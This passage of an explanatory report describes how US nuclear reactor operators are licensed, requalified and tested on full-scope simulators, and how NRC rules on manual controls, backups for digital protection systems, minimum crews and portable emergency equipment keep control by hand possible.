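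NRC staff audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023 and found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. In one, the deadline was a step that the crew could not finish without doing the task first. A pass is weak evidence that a candidate can perform such tasks. Three of the 14 tests also used time limits with no documented reason for the number chosen. The auditors thought the method adequate but asked for better instructions and training.

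### Who writes the examination

Plants write most of the examinations that their own employees take. In the ten fiscal years to 2022, they wrote 389 of the initial examinations and the NRC wrote 35, by the counts in the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013* and 2022. The employer has an interest in a high pass rate, having spent up to two years on each candidate. The NRC limits the conflict in several ways:

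- It draws up the outline of the written paper itself, about six months ahead, by sampling at random from a catalogue of what operators should know. The plant writes questions to fit the outline.
- It reviews and approves every question, task and scenario, and its examiners try out the operating test at the plant before using it.
- Plant staff who see the material sign a security agreement.
- Examiners who used to train any of the candidates cannot work on that examination, and an examiner who failed somebody cannot judge that person's second attempt.
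- The plant may grade the written paper, but the NRC checks the grading. NRC examiners grade the operating test.

The NRC estimates that a plant spends 2,250 hours preparing its own examination, compared with 400 hours supplying documents and answering questions when the NRC writes it. The extra control is evidently worth the effort to plants that prepare their own, since the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing* notes that any plant could ask the agency to write the examination instead.

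The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) judged the agency's oversight "effective, efficient, and reliable" but found gaps in the written guidance. Four of the 15 questions of interpretation that regional offices sent to headquarters in 2023 involved missing or unclear guidance, including on how a candidate proves that they completed their control manipulations. The NRC agreed to fix the guidance and gave the Office of the Inspector General a target date of June 2028. The audit covered how the NRC administers the examination and did not examine whether people who score well on it go on to run a reactor better.

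### How many pass

Nearly all candidates pass the licensing exam on their first attempt. Between 2007 and 2022, 6,769 passed and 449 failed, a pass rate of about 94%. The written paper accounted for 345 of the failures and the operating test for 104. From April 2022 to June 2024, pass rates were higher, at 97.1% overall, 97.5% for the written paper and 99.7% for the operating test.

Rates like these could mean that the candidates are very well prepared or that the examination is too easy, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. They exclude everyone who dropped out of the course or whom the plant decided not to put forward, and a plant has good reason to hold back a doubtful candidate. The NRC itself mentions more selective and demanding training as one possible reason for improving results among senior operators. The NRC writes few of the examinations, so it is also hard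 to tell whether the ones plants write are easier. The figures do show that most of the selection happens before the federal examination, where the regulator does not see it.

A candidate who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. Each new application must describe the candidate's additional training. A candidate who passed one half of the exam can ask to retake only the other half.

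### What the licence allows and demands

A licence covers only the plant or particular reactors named in it, and only the controls it specifies. An operator who moves to another company's plant has to qualify there, even if the reactor is the same model. The NRC can waive the examination for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. The licence lasts six years. The NRC's *Chronology of Significant Events in Operator Licensing Since Three Mile Island* records that the term was two years until 1987. The licence ends early if the holder leaves the job or the plant no longer needs them to have it, and the holder must keep passing requalification for it to stay valid.

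The licence and its obligations belong to the individual operator. Licensed operators must follow the NRC's rules and orders, submit to drug and alcohol testing, and report a felony conviction within 30 days. They may not drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area, on duty or off. The NRC can suspend or revoke an individual's licence, and it considers past violations and reprimands at renewal. The Atomic Energy Act also provides for civil penalties, and for criminal penalties if a violation is wilful. Under separate federal provisions, the plant's compulsory insurance and an industry-wide fund pay for damage from an accident.

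Personal licensing gives operators some independence from their employer, since an operator who breaks a licence condition on a manager's orders risks their own livelihood. The protection is incomplete because the employer also trains operators, certifies their competence and can end a licence by declaring that it no longer needs the operator in the job.

### Who certifies operators in other countries

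Canada's system is the closest to the American one. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission certifies control room operators and shift supervisors individually, for five years at a time. Its staff used to set and mark the examinations, but the plants now do this under the commission's rules. Canadian plants therefore do more of the testing than American ones, where federal examiners still run the operating test.

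Électricité de France, which owns and runs France's power reactors, trains its staff and authorises them for their posts. The French regulator inspects how the company does this but does not license individual operators. The British system is similar but gives the regulator a veto. Under a standard condition of every nuclear site licence, the company appoints "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations that affect safety. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation considers one of them unfit and notifies the company, that person must stop doing this work.

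In Japan, the person in charge of each shift must pass an outside assessment against government criteria, while the utilities qualify the operators who work under that person. A plant must also have a chief reactor engineer who has passed a state examination.

The safety standards of the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency permit all of these arrangements. They make the operating company responsible for having competent staff and recommend the systems approach to training. Under the standards, people in key posts should also be formally authorised, either by the regulator or by the company, depending on national law.

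No published study appears to show that one licensing arrangement is safer than another, and a good study would be difficult to do. Serious accidents are too rare to compare, and countries that differ in who signs the licence also differ in their reactors, utilities and other regulations. France has run dozens of reactors for decades without individual federal-style licences, which suggests that such licences are not essential where one large, closely inspected company does the training. The crew at Three Mile Island was licensed, but the examination had not tested the knowledge they needed, which is evidence that licences are not sufficient either. The content of training and testing probably matters more than who signs the licence, though that is also a judgement from a few cases.

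## Requalification and the full-scope simulator

The NRC examines operators only until they are licensed. After that, the plant's owner retrains them and writes and marks their tests, while NRC inspectors check samples of the work. Operators depend on this training more as plants become more reliable. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) notes in its simulator standard that plants now routinely run from one refuelling to the next without stopping, so operators get less experience of anything except steady running.

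### The two-year cycle

Section 55.59 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Subpart F—Licenses*) requires each plant to have an NRC-approved requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months, and to start the next one promptly when it ends. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a comprehensive written examination during each programme. These rules may change, because in September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

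The NRC takes "each year" to mean each calendar year, so a plant could legally test an operator in January and not again until December of the following year. Plants typically keep a more regular schedule, according to *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure NRC inspectors follow. They hold one operating test near the middle of the 24 months and a second near the end, together with the written examination.

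Section 55.59 also lists 27 kinds of operation for operators to practise. They practise 12 of these every year, including startup, shutdown, manual control of the water supply to the steam generators, and the loss of coolant, feedwater or electrical power. The yearly practice also covers the behaviour of primary water that has reached its boiling point, which confused the crew at Three Mile Island. Operators practise the other 15 every two years, including control rods that will not move and a fault in an automatic control system that affects reactivity. They can use the simulator for any operation they do not perform in the plant, and senior operators get credit for directing the work.

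With the NRC's approval, a plant can replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis, under the systems approach to training that also governs the initial course. Much of what operators practise then depends on which tasks the plant thinks they might forget.

Plants usually divide the 24 months into training cycles. In each cycle, instructors teach the same material to a different crew each week until every crew has had it. The regulation does not set a minimum number of hours, so the total depends largely on how many crews share the work. At a plant with six crews, for example, each could spend one week in six in training. That would be eight or nine weeks a year, or about 350 hours at 40 hours a week. The real total would probably be lower, because refuelling outages interrupt training.

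The written examination is much shorter than the one for a new licence. NRC inspectors expect at least 30 questions. Operators may use reference documents for some questions, so inspectors mark a question as flawed if an operator could answer it just by finding the right page. They also mark a question as flawed if two or more of the wrong answers are not believable.

The operating test has the same two parts as the licensing test, a walk-through and simulator scenarios. In the walk-through, each operator performs at least five tasks alone: two in the control room or simulator, two in the plant and one of any kind. At least two of the five must be tasks in which the normal method fails. Each operator also takes part in at least two simulator scenarios with a crew.

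### A steam generator tube rupture

NRC inspectors expect every scenario to contain at least five malfunctions, including one after the crew has begun using its emergency procedures. At least two events must require the procedures for abnormal conditions, and at least one must be a major disturbance that takes the crew beyond the basic procedure for a scram. The crew must also apply the plant's licensed operating limits at least once and complete at least two critical tasks. An event counts only if the operators can take an action that an evaluator can check.

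A steam generator tube rupture fits this format well. A steam generator contains thousands of thin metal tubes, with primary water inside at roughly 2,200 pounds per square inch and secondary water outside at less than half that pressure. If a tube breaks, radioactive primary water pours into the secondary side, whose steam lines leave the containment building and have relief valves that open into the air.

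The automatic response keeps the core covered but does not stop the leak. As the primary pressure falls, the protection system starts the emergency pumps. They refill the primary loop and keep its pressure up, so more water flows through the broken tube and gradually fills the damaged steam generator. If water gets into the steam line, it could damage the line or make a relief valve stick open, and radioactive water would then escape outdoors.

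The table gives an invented scenario that meets the minimums, for a plant of the Westinghouse type.

| Malfunction | What the crew sees | What the crew should do |
|---|---|---|
| A pressuriser level sensor fails | One reading drops while the others stay steady, and the automatic control reacts to the false reading | Take over the control by hand, select a good sensor and check the operating limits |
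| The pump that tops up the primary loop stops | A low-flow alarm | Start the standby pump |
| A steam generator tube breaks | Pressuriser level and pressure fall, radiation alarms sound on the steam side, and the level in one steam generator rises unexpectedly | Scram the reactor and make sure that the emergency pumps start |
| One emergency pump does not start automatically | Its indicator shows that it is stopped | Start it by hand |
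| The main steam valve on the damaged generator will not close | Its indicator still shows that it is open | Close the valves on the other generators' steam lines and any remaining paths for the steam |

The crew then has to stop the leak, which takes four main steps:

1. The operators identify the damaged steam generator from its radiation and water level, shut off its steam, and stop feeding it once the water covers the tubes.
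2. They release steam from the undamaged generators to cool the primary water. The procedure gives a target temperature, low enough that the water will not boil when they reduce its pressure.
3. They lower the primary pressure, normally by spraying cooler water into the pressuriser, until it is close to the pressure in the damaged generator. Little water then flows through the break.
4. They stop the emergency pumps, after checking that the primary water is safely below boiling, that its pressure is steady, that the pressuriser has enough water, and that an undamaged generator can still remove heat.

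In the last step the crew turns off safety equipment that started as designed. The crew at Three Mile Island did this too, but these operators first confirm from several readings that the core no longer needs the extra water. A crew trained only to leave the emergency pumps running would handle this accident badly.

One critical task is to isolate the damaged generator. The evaluators need to agree in advance on a limit for failure, such as the point at which the crew can no longer use the normal procedure for this accident. Another critical task is to lower the pressure and stop the pumps before the generator overfills. This task has a natural limit for failure, because the evaluators can see on the simulator whether water has reached the steam line.

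### Grading and retesting

The plant's own evaluators grade the scenarios, judging the crew as a unit, mainly on whether it completed the critical tasks, and each member individually. An operator who began shutting valves on the wrong steam generator could fail even if a colleague noticed and the crew passed. NRC inspectors look for clear communication, quick action in the safe direction, correct use of procedures and alarms, and good direction from the supervisor.

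NRC examiners grade new candidates on a points system. A candidate loses three points for one critical error and fails the simulator test for more than one, according to an NRC presentation on the 2021 examination standards. An examiner can also recommend failing a candidate with a passing score if the error had serious safety consequences, but headquarters has to agree. Requalification grading follows each plant's approved training programme, so it can differ between plants.

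After a failure, the plant normally takes the operator or crew off shift duties, retrains them and tests them again. The NRC can require extra training, and evidence of it, before they return. NRC inspectors check that the retest is about as demanding as the original:

- A written retest has at least 30 questions.
- A walk-through retest has at least five tasks, and a simulator retest has at least two scenarios, with the usual minimum of events.
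- No item can be an exact copy of one from the failed test. Each event in a scenario has to change enough that the correct response is different.
- Fewer than half the items can have appeared earlier in the same training cycle.

In suitable cases, the plant can retest an operator who failed individually during a crew scenario with one or more individual tasks.

These rules make it hard to pass a retest by memorising the answer to the first one. For the tube rupture, the instructors could disable the normal pressuriser spray, so that the crew has to lower the pressure another way. Moving the break to another steam generator would not be enough if the crew would still take the same steps.

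### Keeping a licence active

To stay on duty, an operator must pass the tests and, under a separate rule, section 55.53, work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job.

An operator who works too few hours to stay active keeps the licence but may not use it. To return, the operator must work at least 40 hours in the position they are going to fill, under the direction of a licensed colleague. These hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required handover procedures. A plant representative then certifies that the operator's qualifications are current. The eCFR text requires much less at research and test reactors, where operators need four hours a quarter to stay active and six supervised hours to return.

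Plants often have licensed staff who work mainly in offices or in training. These staff must still complete requalification, because they could return to the control room after about a week of supervised work. Inspectors check the records of at least one person who has returned this way, and which positions the plant counts towards the quarterly minimum.

The shift rule keeps operators familiar with the current state of the plant, their colleagues and the routine. It does much less for emergency skills, because five quiet shifts at full power count the same as five shifts starting up the reactor. Operators practice taking over from failed automation almost entirely in the simulator, so the simulator has to behave like the plant.

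### What makes a simulator good enough

A full-scope simulator has two parts that need to match the plant: the room and the computer model that calculates how the plant would respond when a pipe breaks or an operator turns a switch. The NRC uses the term "physical fidelity" for how closely the room's panels, instruments, controls and labels resemble those in the real control room.

The current rule, *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* in the eCFR, requires the simulator to show the expected response to operators' actions and to normal, disturbed and accident conditions. The simulator must be able to run every operation listed in section 55.59 that applies to the plant. If new candidates use it for their required control manipulations, its model must also match the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The rule covers only conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", so a simulator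 can comply without being realistic in an accident its designers left out.

The rules were much looser when Three Mile Island's operators trained in Lynchburg. Even the 1981 edition of the American Nuclear Society's simulator standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, only addressed how closely a simulator had to match its "reference plant". According to the NRC's *Task I.A.4*, which records how the agency dealt with simulators after the accident, nothing required that plant to be the one where the trainees worked.

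In the best-documented case of a simulator and a plant behaving differently, the Lynchburg simulator could not reproduce the readings that misled the crew at Three Mile Island. Brookhaven National Laboratory later found similar weaknesses in other simulators. It concluded that existing simulators were acceptable only close to normal operating conditions and had significant trouble modeling mixtures of steam and water. The NRC was then considering a simulator for its own staff, and these findings were an argument against it.

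The NRC's 1987 rule led every licensed plant to acquire its own simulator. Owners certified that their simulators met the 1985 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 and periodically sent the NRC performance test results. The NRC (2001) then dropped both the certification and the routine reports on uncorrected test failures. Owners still have to test the simulator throughout its life, keep each result for four years or until a newer one replaces it, and correct any differences they find. They must also have a list of uncorrected test failures ready whenever the NRC comes to examine candidates or inspect requalification.

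To test a simulator, engineers compare it with recordings from the real plant. Few plants have recordings of serious accidents, so for those they use "best-estimate" calculations, which aim to predict what would happen without the deliberate pessimism of a licensing analysis. They also run the scenarios that instructors plan to use. Experts then check that the main readings move in the expected direction and that the simulator produces all the right alarms and automatic actions, with no false ones. The NRC accepts this simpler check, according to its *simulator faqs* page, because detailed comparisons may be impractical for events deep in the emergency procedures.

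That compromise is sensible, but it leaves the evidence for realism weakest in the most serious accidents. In the tube rupture scenario, the damaged steam generator might take 40 minutes to fill on the simulator but only 20 in the plant, and a check of only the direction of change would not catch the error. A crew could complete its critical tasks comfortably in training and then run out of time in the plant.

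When the NRC assessed the case for better simulators in the early 1980s, it had no studies linking realism to operators' error rates. Its contractor, the Pacific Northwest Laboratory, assumed that more realistic, site-specific simulators would reduce errors by 30%. After Three Mile Island, it is easy to believe that such simulators would reduce errors, but the laboratory based the 30% figure mainly on engineering judgement.

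### How the NRC inspects requalification

At least two NRC inspectors review each plant's programme every two years. The review takes about 96 hours, including a week on site, preferably while operators are taking their tests. At least one inspector must be a qualified examiner for reactors from the same manufacturer as the plant's. The inspectors review a complete written exam, at least ten walk-through tasks and four scenarios. They watch some of the tests and check whether they agree with the plant's decisions on who passed. They also review one whole crew's training, test and shift records, and the simulator's list of known faults.

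The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the plant all year, add shorter checks. At a typical site, they observe operators four times a year in the real control room and four times in training or tests, for about four hours each time. They choose busy periods for the control room observations, such as startups or the aftermath of a scram.

Since January 2025, the two-yearly review has also covered operators' mistakes in the real plant. Inspectors choose significant mistakes and check whether training changed as a result. If managers decided against more training, inspectors also check whether that decision was reasonable. The NRC had deleted a similar part of the procedure in 2018. It was right to restore it, because errors in the plant are among the few signs of training quality that do not come from the plant's own tests.

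A 2026 NRC staff proposal would cut the total time for routine inspections from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. The cuts would affect reactor safety inspections, among other areas.

### Failure rates

Each year, the NRC calculates the percentage of tested operators who failed any part of their requalification tests and the percentage of tested crews that failed on the simulator. A failure rate above 20% counts as a performance deficiency, although usually not as a violation of the regulations. At 40%, the NRC raises the finding from Green, its lowest rating for safety significance, to White, which leads to extra inspection.

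A plant with 38 licensed operators in six crews would exceed 20% if eight operators or two crews failed, and would reach the White level if 16 operators or three crews failed. One failed crew would therefore not count as a deficiency in the programme, although that crew would still need retraining.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) acknowledges that both thresholds came from expert judgement, and says experience has shown them to work. In 2005 the NRC was somewhat stricter about crews. It gave a White rating when more than 33% of crews failed and a Yellow, the next level up, when more than 50% did. It reserved the top rating, Red, for a plant where more than half the crews had failed and at least one of those had gone back on shift without retraining.

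The NRC publishes a national failure rate for the licensing examination but does not appear to publish one for requalification. A requalification rate would be at least as hard to interpret as the licensing pass rate, because in requalification the plant also grades the operating test. Inspectors review the quality of the tests and the marking, but they see only a sample.

The NRC also rates every simulator fault as Green unless it has contributed to a real operator error. It reasons that errors have many other causes, including poor procedures, stress and lack of time. That is true of most errors, but it is a weak basis for judging faults in how a simulator models accidents. The Lynchburg simulator would not have led anyone at Three Mile Island to make a visible mistake until the day of the accident, when the plant behaved in a way the simulator could not reproduce.

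### Leaked and repeated questions

A plant tests its crews over several weeks, so those who go first could tell the others what to expect. Federal rules forbid any activity, deliberate or not, that would make a test unfair or inconsistent. Plants write several versions of each test, lock the simulator while setting it up, and keep people who have done a particular task apart from those who have not. An operator who helped write or check a question cannot be tested on it.

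Requalification exams may still repeat items from earlier weeks of the cycle, as long as repeated items make up less than half of each written exam, set of walk-through tasks or group of scenario events. The rule for new candidates is much stricter. In *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of questions and answers, the NRC told a plant that it could not reuse tasks and scenarios the next day, even if the candidates signed a confidentiality agreement.

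The NRC describes two cases in which these protections failed. At one plant, several problems with test security affected most or all of the licensed operators. Inspectors found no evidence that any operator would otherwise have failed the tests or had made mistakes in the plant, but they still rated the finding White. At the other plant, the tests repeated too many items. The plant and the inspectors found that scores on the repeated parts were similar to scores on tests with no repeats. They concluded that the repetition had made no difference, and the finding stayed Green.

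The comparison in the second case is fair evidence that crews had not been passing answers to one another. It would not show whether operators had learned the plant's whole question bank, because that would raise both sets of scores.

### Do crews just learn the scenarios?

A plant has a limited number of emergency procedures, and its instructors build simulator scenarios to exercise them. After ten years, an operator has probably seen several tube ruptures and knows roughly how each one will go. Operators also know that a test will contain at least five malfunctions, so they expect trouble in a way they would not on an ordinary night shift. A crew could therefore do very well in its tests and still be slow to notice a real fault, or not know what to do when the fault does not resemble any of the scenarios.

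In 2011 the NRC compared operator exams to the regular tests of plant equipment. The comparison is useful because operators are partly a backup for the automation, and backups need to be tested. But operators, unlike standby pumps, learn what their tests will be.

This criticism has good replies. Tests must differ from year to year, and operators in different weeks of a cycle must face a variety of major disturbances. Extra malfunctions change what the crew has to do even when the main accident is familiar. Symptom-based procedures are meant to work even for faults the crew has never seen. Some repetition is deliberate, because a crew that has isolated a damaged steam generator many times should do it faster and with fewer mistakes. Pilots practise familiar engine failures for the same reason.

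These replies are convincing for tube ruptures and other accidents that engineers understand well. They are less convincing for an accident nobody has thought of, since every variation comes from faults that the instructors can imagine and the simulator can model. Rules against leaking test scenarios keep the test fair, but they do not make the scenarios cover more of what could really happen.

The NRC could learn more by testing crews on scenarios that its own examiners wrote and the plant has never used. Section 55.59 already allows the agency to run the requalification tests itself, but under its current guidance it should do so only if it has lost confidence in a plant's own testing, for example after serious problems with both the written and operating tests or after a test leak.

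## Rules that keep control by hand possible

Simulator training is useful only if the plant has controls to match it. To start an emergency pump by hand, an operator needs a room that people can still work in, a switch that works after the protection system has failed, and enough time. US rules address all three needs, some through binding regulations and others through policy and guidance that the NRC can change more easily.

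### The control room and the panel outside it

Applicants for a construction permit must state the main design criteria for their plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* added minimum criteria to the regulations in 1971. Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the plant in normal conditions and keep it safe in an accident. Nobody working there may receive more than 5 rem of radiation over the whole accident, the same as the yearly limit for a US radiation worker.

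Designers meet that limit with thick walls and a ventilation system that filters the incoming air. Calculations alone did not reliably predict how well this works. By 2003, about 30% of plants had measured the leakage into their control rooms with a tracer gas, and all but one found more outside air leaking in than the designers had assumed.

Criterion 19 also covers the loss of the control room. Equipment elsewhere must be able to bring the reactor promptly to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped and steam carries away the decay heat. With suitable procedures, the crew must then be able to reach cold shutdown from outside the control room. Plants typically have a remote shutdown panel for this, with switches that disconnect the control room's circuits so that a fire there cannot trigger false commands to pumps and valves.

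In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation, and the damage disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC responded with Appendix R, a fire protection rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. It requires that after any single fire, one complete set of equipment for hot shutdown still works from the control room or from emergency control stations. For cold shutdown, the rule allows a fire to damage both sets if staff can repair one within 72 hours using what they have on site.

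### A switch for every protective action

The NRC's regulations on protection systems adopt standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to the NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), plants with construction permits from 1971 to May 1999 must meet either the older IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. Later applicants must meet IEEE 603, and plants with permits from before 1971 may instead follow the terms on which they were licensed.

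Both standards require that operators in the control room be able to start by hand each protective action that the protection system starts automatically. One switch has to start a whole set of equipment, so that an operator does not have to start every pump and open every valve separately. The switch should also depend on as little other equipment as possible.

In February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled for a scram, but neither trip breaker opened. Less than half a minute later, an operator turned the manual switch and the control rods fell. The automatic signal acted on only one coil in each breaker, and the mechanism attached to that coil had stuck. The manual switch also powered a second coil. If it had powered only the first, turning it would probably have done nothing. The NRC then had plants connect the automatic signal to both coils.

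### Backup controls for digital protection

Digital protection systems make this kind of separation more important, because all four channels may run the same software. The NRC commissioners' 1993 policy on common-cause failure requires an applicant to assume, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis, that a software fault has disabled the digital protection system. The applicant must then show that different equipment could perform its function.

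The policy also calls for separate displays and manual controls in the control room for five functions: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough water in the primary loop, sealing the containment building and keeping it intact. Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's guidance for its reviewers, explains how to judge a design against the policy. Designers usually run a wire from the manual switch to a point in the circuit beyond the last piece of software. Operators need the separate displays as much as the switches, because if they see only false readings from the failed system, they have no reason to act.

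The commissioners relaxed the policy in 2023. According to the NRC, applicants can now rely more on estimates of how likely and how harmful a common-cause failure would be, and on safeguards other than different equipment. They can also propose an alternative to the separate displays and controls if the design is comparably safe. The NRC still requires a manual switch for each automatic protective action, but it normally expects, rather than requires, a switch that would survive a software failure.

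In December 2025, the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which has a new clause on common-cause failure. Only the clause's first sentence would be binding. That sentence requires designers to address common-cause failures that could weaken or defeat a safety function, but does not specify manual controls as the remedy. The NRC had scheduled the final rule for October 30, 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC does not appear to have published the rule by early December, so the 1991 edition still applies.

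A second change concerns who checks a digital upgrade. Section 50.59 of the regulations lets a plant make some changes without asking the NRC first, and in 2018 the NRC issued guidance on using this route for digital equipment. Many plants understood the guidance to exclude the protection system. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, the agency published a draft (docket NRC-2026-5248) that would remove the wording that gave this impression. The draft also clarifies that a plant can address software common-cause failure with a "qualitative assessment," in which engineers argue that a failure is sufficiently unlikely based on the design, the quality of the development work and past experience.

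Comments on the draft guidance are due by December 20, and the NRC has not yet decided whether to issue it. The industry had asked for easier upgrades, and the NRC held a workshop in February 2026 on which common-cause failures are realistic enough to consider. Replacing worn-out analogue equipment may well make plants safer. But a plant owner who concludes that the software will not fail has less reason to pay for separate manual controls, and under the draft the NRC might review that reasoning only after the new system is running. The draft does not repeal the policy on separate controls or the requirement for manual switches.

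### Dividing the work between machines and people

A manual control is useful only if somebody can reach it in time. Designers therefore automate the actions that must happen fastest, including the scram and the first injection of emergency water after a large pipe breaks. The rules for advanced reactors in the eCFR require applicants to state which safety functions depend on people, on automation, or on natural processes and passive equipment.

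The same reasoning applies to backups. When Duke Energy installed digital protection at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, it added a separate automatic system to start the low-pressure emergency pumps, because operators would have had too little time to start them by hand after a large break.

People can be given the slower jobs. The NRC accepts a credited human action, meaning one that the plant's safety analysis relies on, only if the time required is less than the time available by an adequate margin. Engineers calculate the time available from a model of the accident. To measure the time required, they run crews through the accident on a simulator and time staff walking to equipment elsewhere in the plant.

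The steam generator tube rupture from the last section is an example, here with invented but realistic numbers. Suppose the damaged steam generator has room for another 22,500 gallons before water reaches the steam line, and it fills at an average of 450 gallons a minute. The crew then has 50 minutes after the tube breaks. The table shows the slowest crew's times on the simulator.

| Step | Time taken |
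|---|---|
| Recognise the break and isolate the damaged generator | 14 minutes |
| Cool the primary water | 13 minutes |
| Lower the primary pressure | 4 minutes |
| Check the conditions and stop the emergency pumps | 4 minutes |
| **Total** | **35 minutes** |

The margin is 15 minutes. If the leak were 20% larger, the generator would fill in about 42 minutes and the margin would fall to seven minutes. Having to close a valve by hand might add ten minutes to the crew's time. The crew could still finish in time with either problem alone, but with both it would be about three minutes late.

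No single number makes a margin adequate. For manual actions during a fire, a panel of experts advising the NRC favoured allowing twice the measured time. The crew in this example would fail that test, because it would need to have 70 minutes available.

Several countries also use a 30-minute convention, under which the plant must get through the first half hour of an accident without help from its operators. German standards contain a version of it, and the designers of Britain's Sizewell B followed it. Operators may act sooner, but the safety analysis cannot depend on their doing so.

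The United States has no general rule of this kind, and its older plants rely on some operator actions within the first half hour. When a plant relies on manual action as the backup for a failed digital protection system, NRC reviewers examine the case more closely if the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. A 35-minute task with 60 minutes available would satisfy the German convention but still get the closer review, because the margin is only 25 minutes.

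Some new designs need no credited human action at all for days, or ever, which is one argument for relaxing the rules on operators.

### Procedures that follow the symptoms

Operators spend part of the time required working out what has happened. Before 1979, a crew had to identify the accident and then pick the procedure written for it. A wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions, and there might be no procedure for a combination of faults.

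Symptom-based procedures reduce this dependence on diagnosis. In the version for Westinghouse plants, the crew opens the same procedure after every scram and checks that the chain reaction has stopped, the emergency equipment has power, and emergency cooling is running if the plant needs it. Each step has two columns, one for the expected result and one for what to do if the crew does not get it.

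Later steps use the readings to direct the crew to a procedure for a particular kind of accident, such as a tube rupture. Diagnosis therefore still matters, because the right procedure brings the plant to a safe state faster. Meanwhile another person, often the shift's technical adviser, keeps checking six safety functions in a fixed order of priority:

1. The chain reaction has stopped.
2. The core is getting enough cooling.
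3. A steam generator or another route can carry the heat away.
4. The reactor vessel is not at risk from sudden cooling under high pressure.
5. The containment building is sound.
6. The primary loop has the right amount of water.

Each safety function has a short flowchart that ends in a colour. Red means the crew should leave whatever procedure it is using and restore the function at once. For example, the core cooling flowchart ends in red if the water or steam leaving the core is hotter than 1,200°F, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something nobody has thought of.

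This improves on a list of anticipated accidents, but it makes crews more dependent on their instruments. A false reading can lead the crew down the wrong branch of a flowchart, and an instruction to start a pump doesn't help if no pump works.

### Minimum crews and emergency authority

Section 50.54(m) of the regulations contains the table of minimum crews that the NRC introduced in 1983. A site with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two reactor operators on every shift. Two running reactors need two senior operators and three reactor operators if they share a control room, or three senior operators and four reactor operators if they have separate ones. A single reactor that is shut down and cold needs only one of each. The same section contains the rule on staffing the controls, which the Shearon Harris plant breached in 1994.

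The table counts only people with licences. After Three Mile Island, the NRC considered extending section 50.54(m) to unlicensed operators, who would do much of the manual work outside the control room, but the section still leaves them out. Each plant instead has to analyse whether its shift staff could carry out all their emergency duties without anyone having to do two jobs at once. The owners of new plants can ask for an exemption from the minimum numbers. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* covers how much evidence from human-factors studies such a request needs.

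Section 50.54(x) allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately necessary to protect the public, and if no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve the action beforehand, and the plant must tell the NRC within an hour. Because a senior operator is always on shift, the crew can act at any hour without first finding a manager or a regulator.

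The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* applies nearly the same conditions to advanced reactors. For plants licensed under the older rules, a separate eCFR provision allows departures that are immediately necessary for national security. It applies only in an emergency established by Congress or the president, whereas the senior operator can decide alone under section 50.54(x).

This is a sensible way to write such a power, because no set of licence conditions can cover every accident, and an operator who feared punishment for breaking a condition might wait too long to act.

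### Portable pumps and generators

All these arrangements assume that the plant still has some electricity. In March 2011, a tsunami disabled most of the power supplies at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In response, the NRC issued an order on March 12, 2012, requiring each US plant to be able to cool its reactor and spent fuel, and protect the containment building, indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current. The NRC (2019) later made this a general regulation, section 50.155.

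The industry's plan, known as FLEX, has three stages:

- In the first hours, the crew uses installed equipment that needs no alternating current. At a pressurised water reactor this includes a pump driven by the plant's own steam, which feeds the steam generators. Batteries power the instruments, and operators switch off less important equipment to make them last.
- Staff then bring out portable diesel pumps and generators from protected storage on the site. They attach hoses and cables to connections that the plant has installed for this purpose.
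- Larger equipment comes from two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which plan to deliver it to any US plant within 24 hours.

Plants keep at least one more set of the main portable equipment than they have reactors, in case a set fails. Section 50.155 also requires training for the people who would use this equipment, many of whom do not hold an operator's licence.

The portable equipment can be fairly small because decay heat falls quickly. One day after a scram, the 3,000-megawatt reactor described earlier would boil away only about 120 gallons of water a minute, which one portable pump can replace. The plan has much less margin in the first hour, before anyone has had time to lay the hoses. If the steam-driven pump failed immediately, the crew would probably have to improvise.

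### Do manual controls cause more errors than they correct?

Operators can misuse any manual control. In 1979 the crew at Three Mile Island cut back emergency pumps that would have kept the core covered, which they could not have done if the designers had left out the control. A critic could reasonably argue that automatic equipment is now reliable enough to run without operator intervention.

This objection is much weaker against controls that start safety equipment than against controls that stop it. Scramming a healthy reactor loses some electricity production and puts some strain on the plant but does not usually endanger anyone, while stopping an emergency pump at the wrong time can destroy the core. The standards therefore treat starting and stopping differently. IEEE 603 requires a protective action to continue until it is complete, and an operator must take a deliberate step to return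 the equipment to normal. Plants' procedures then base the decision to stop a pump on several readings.

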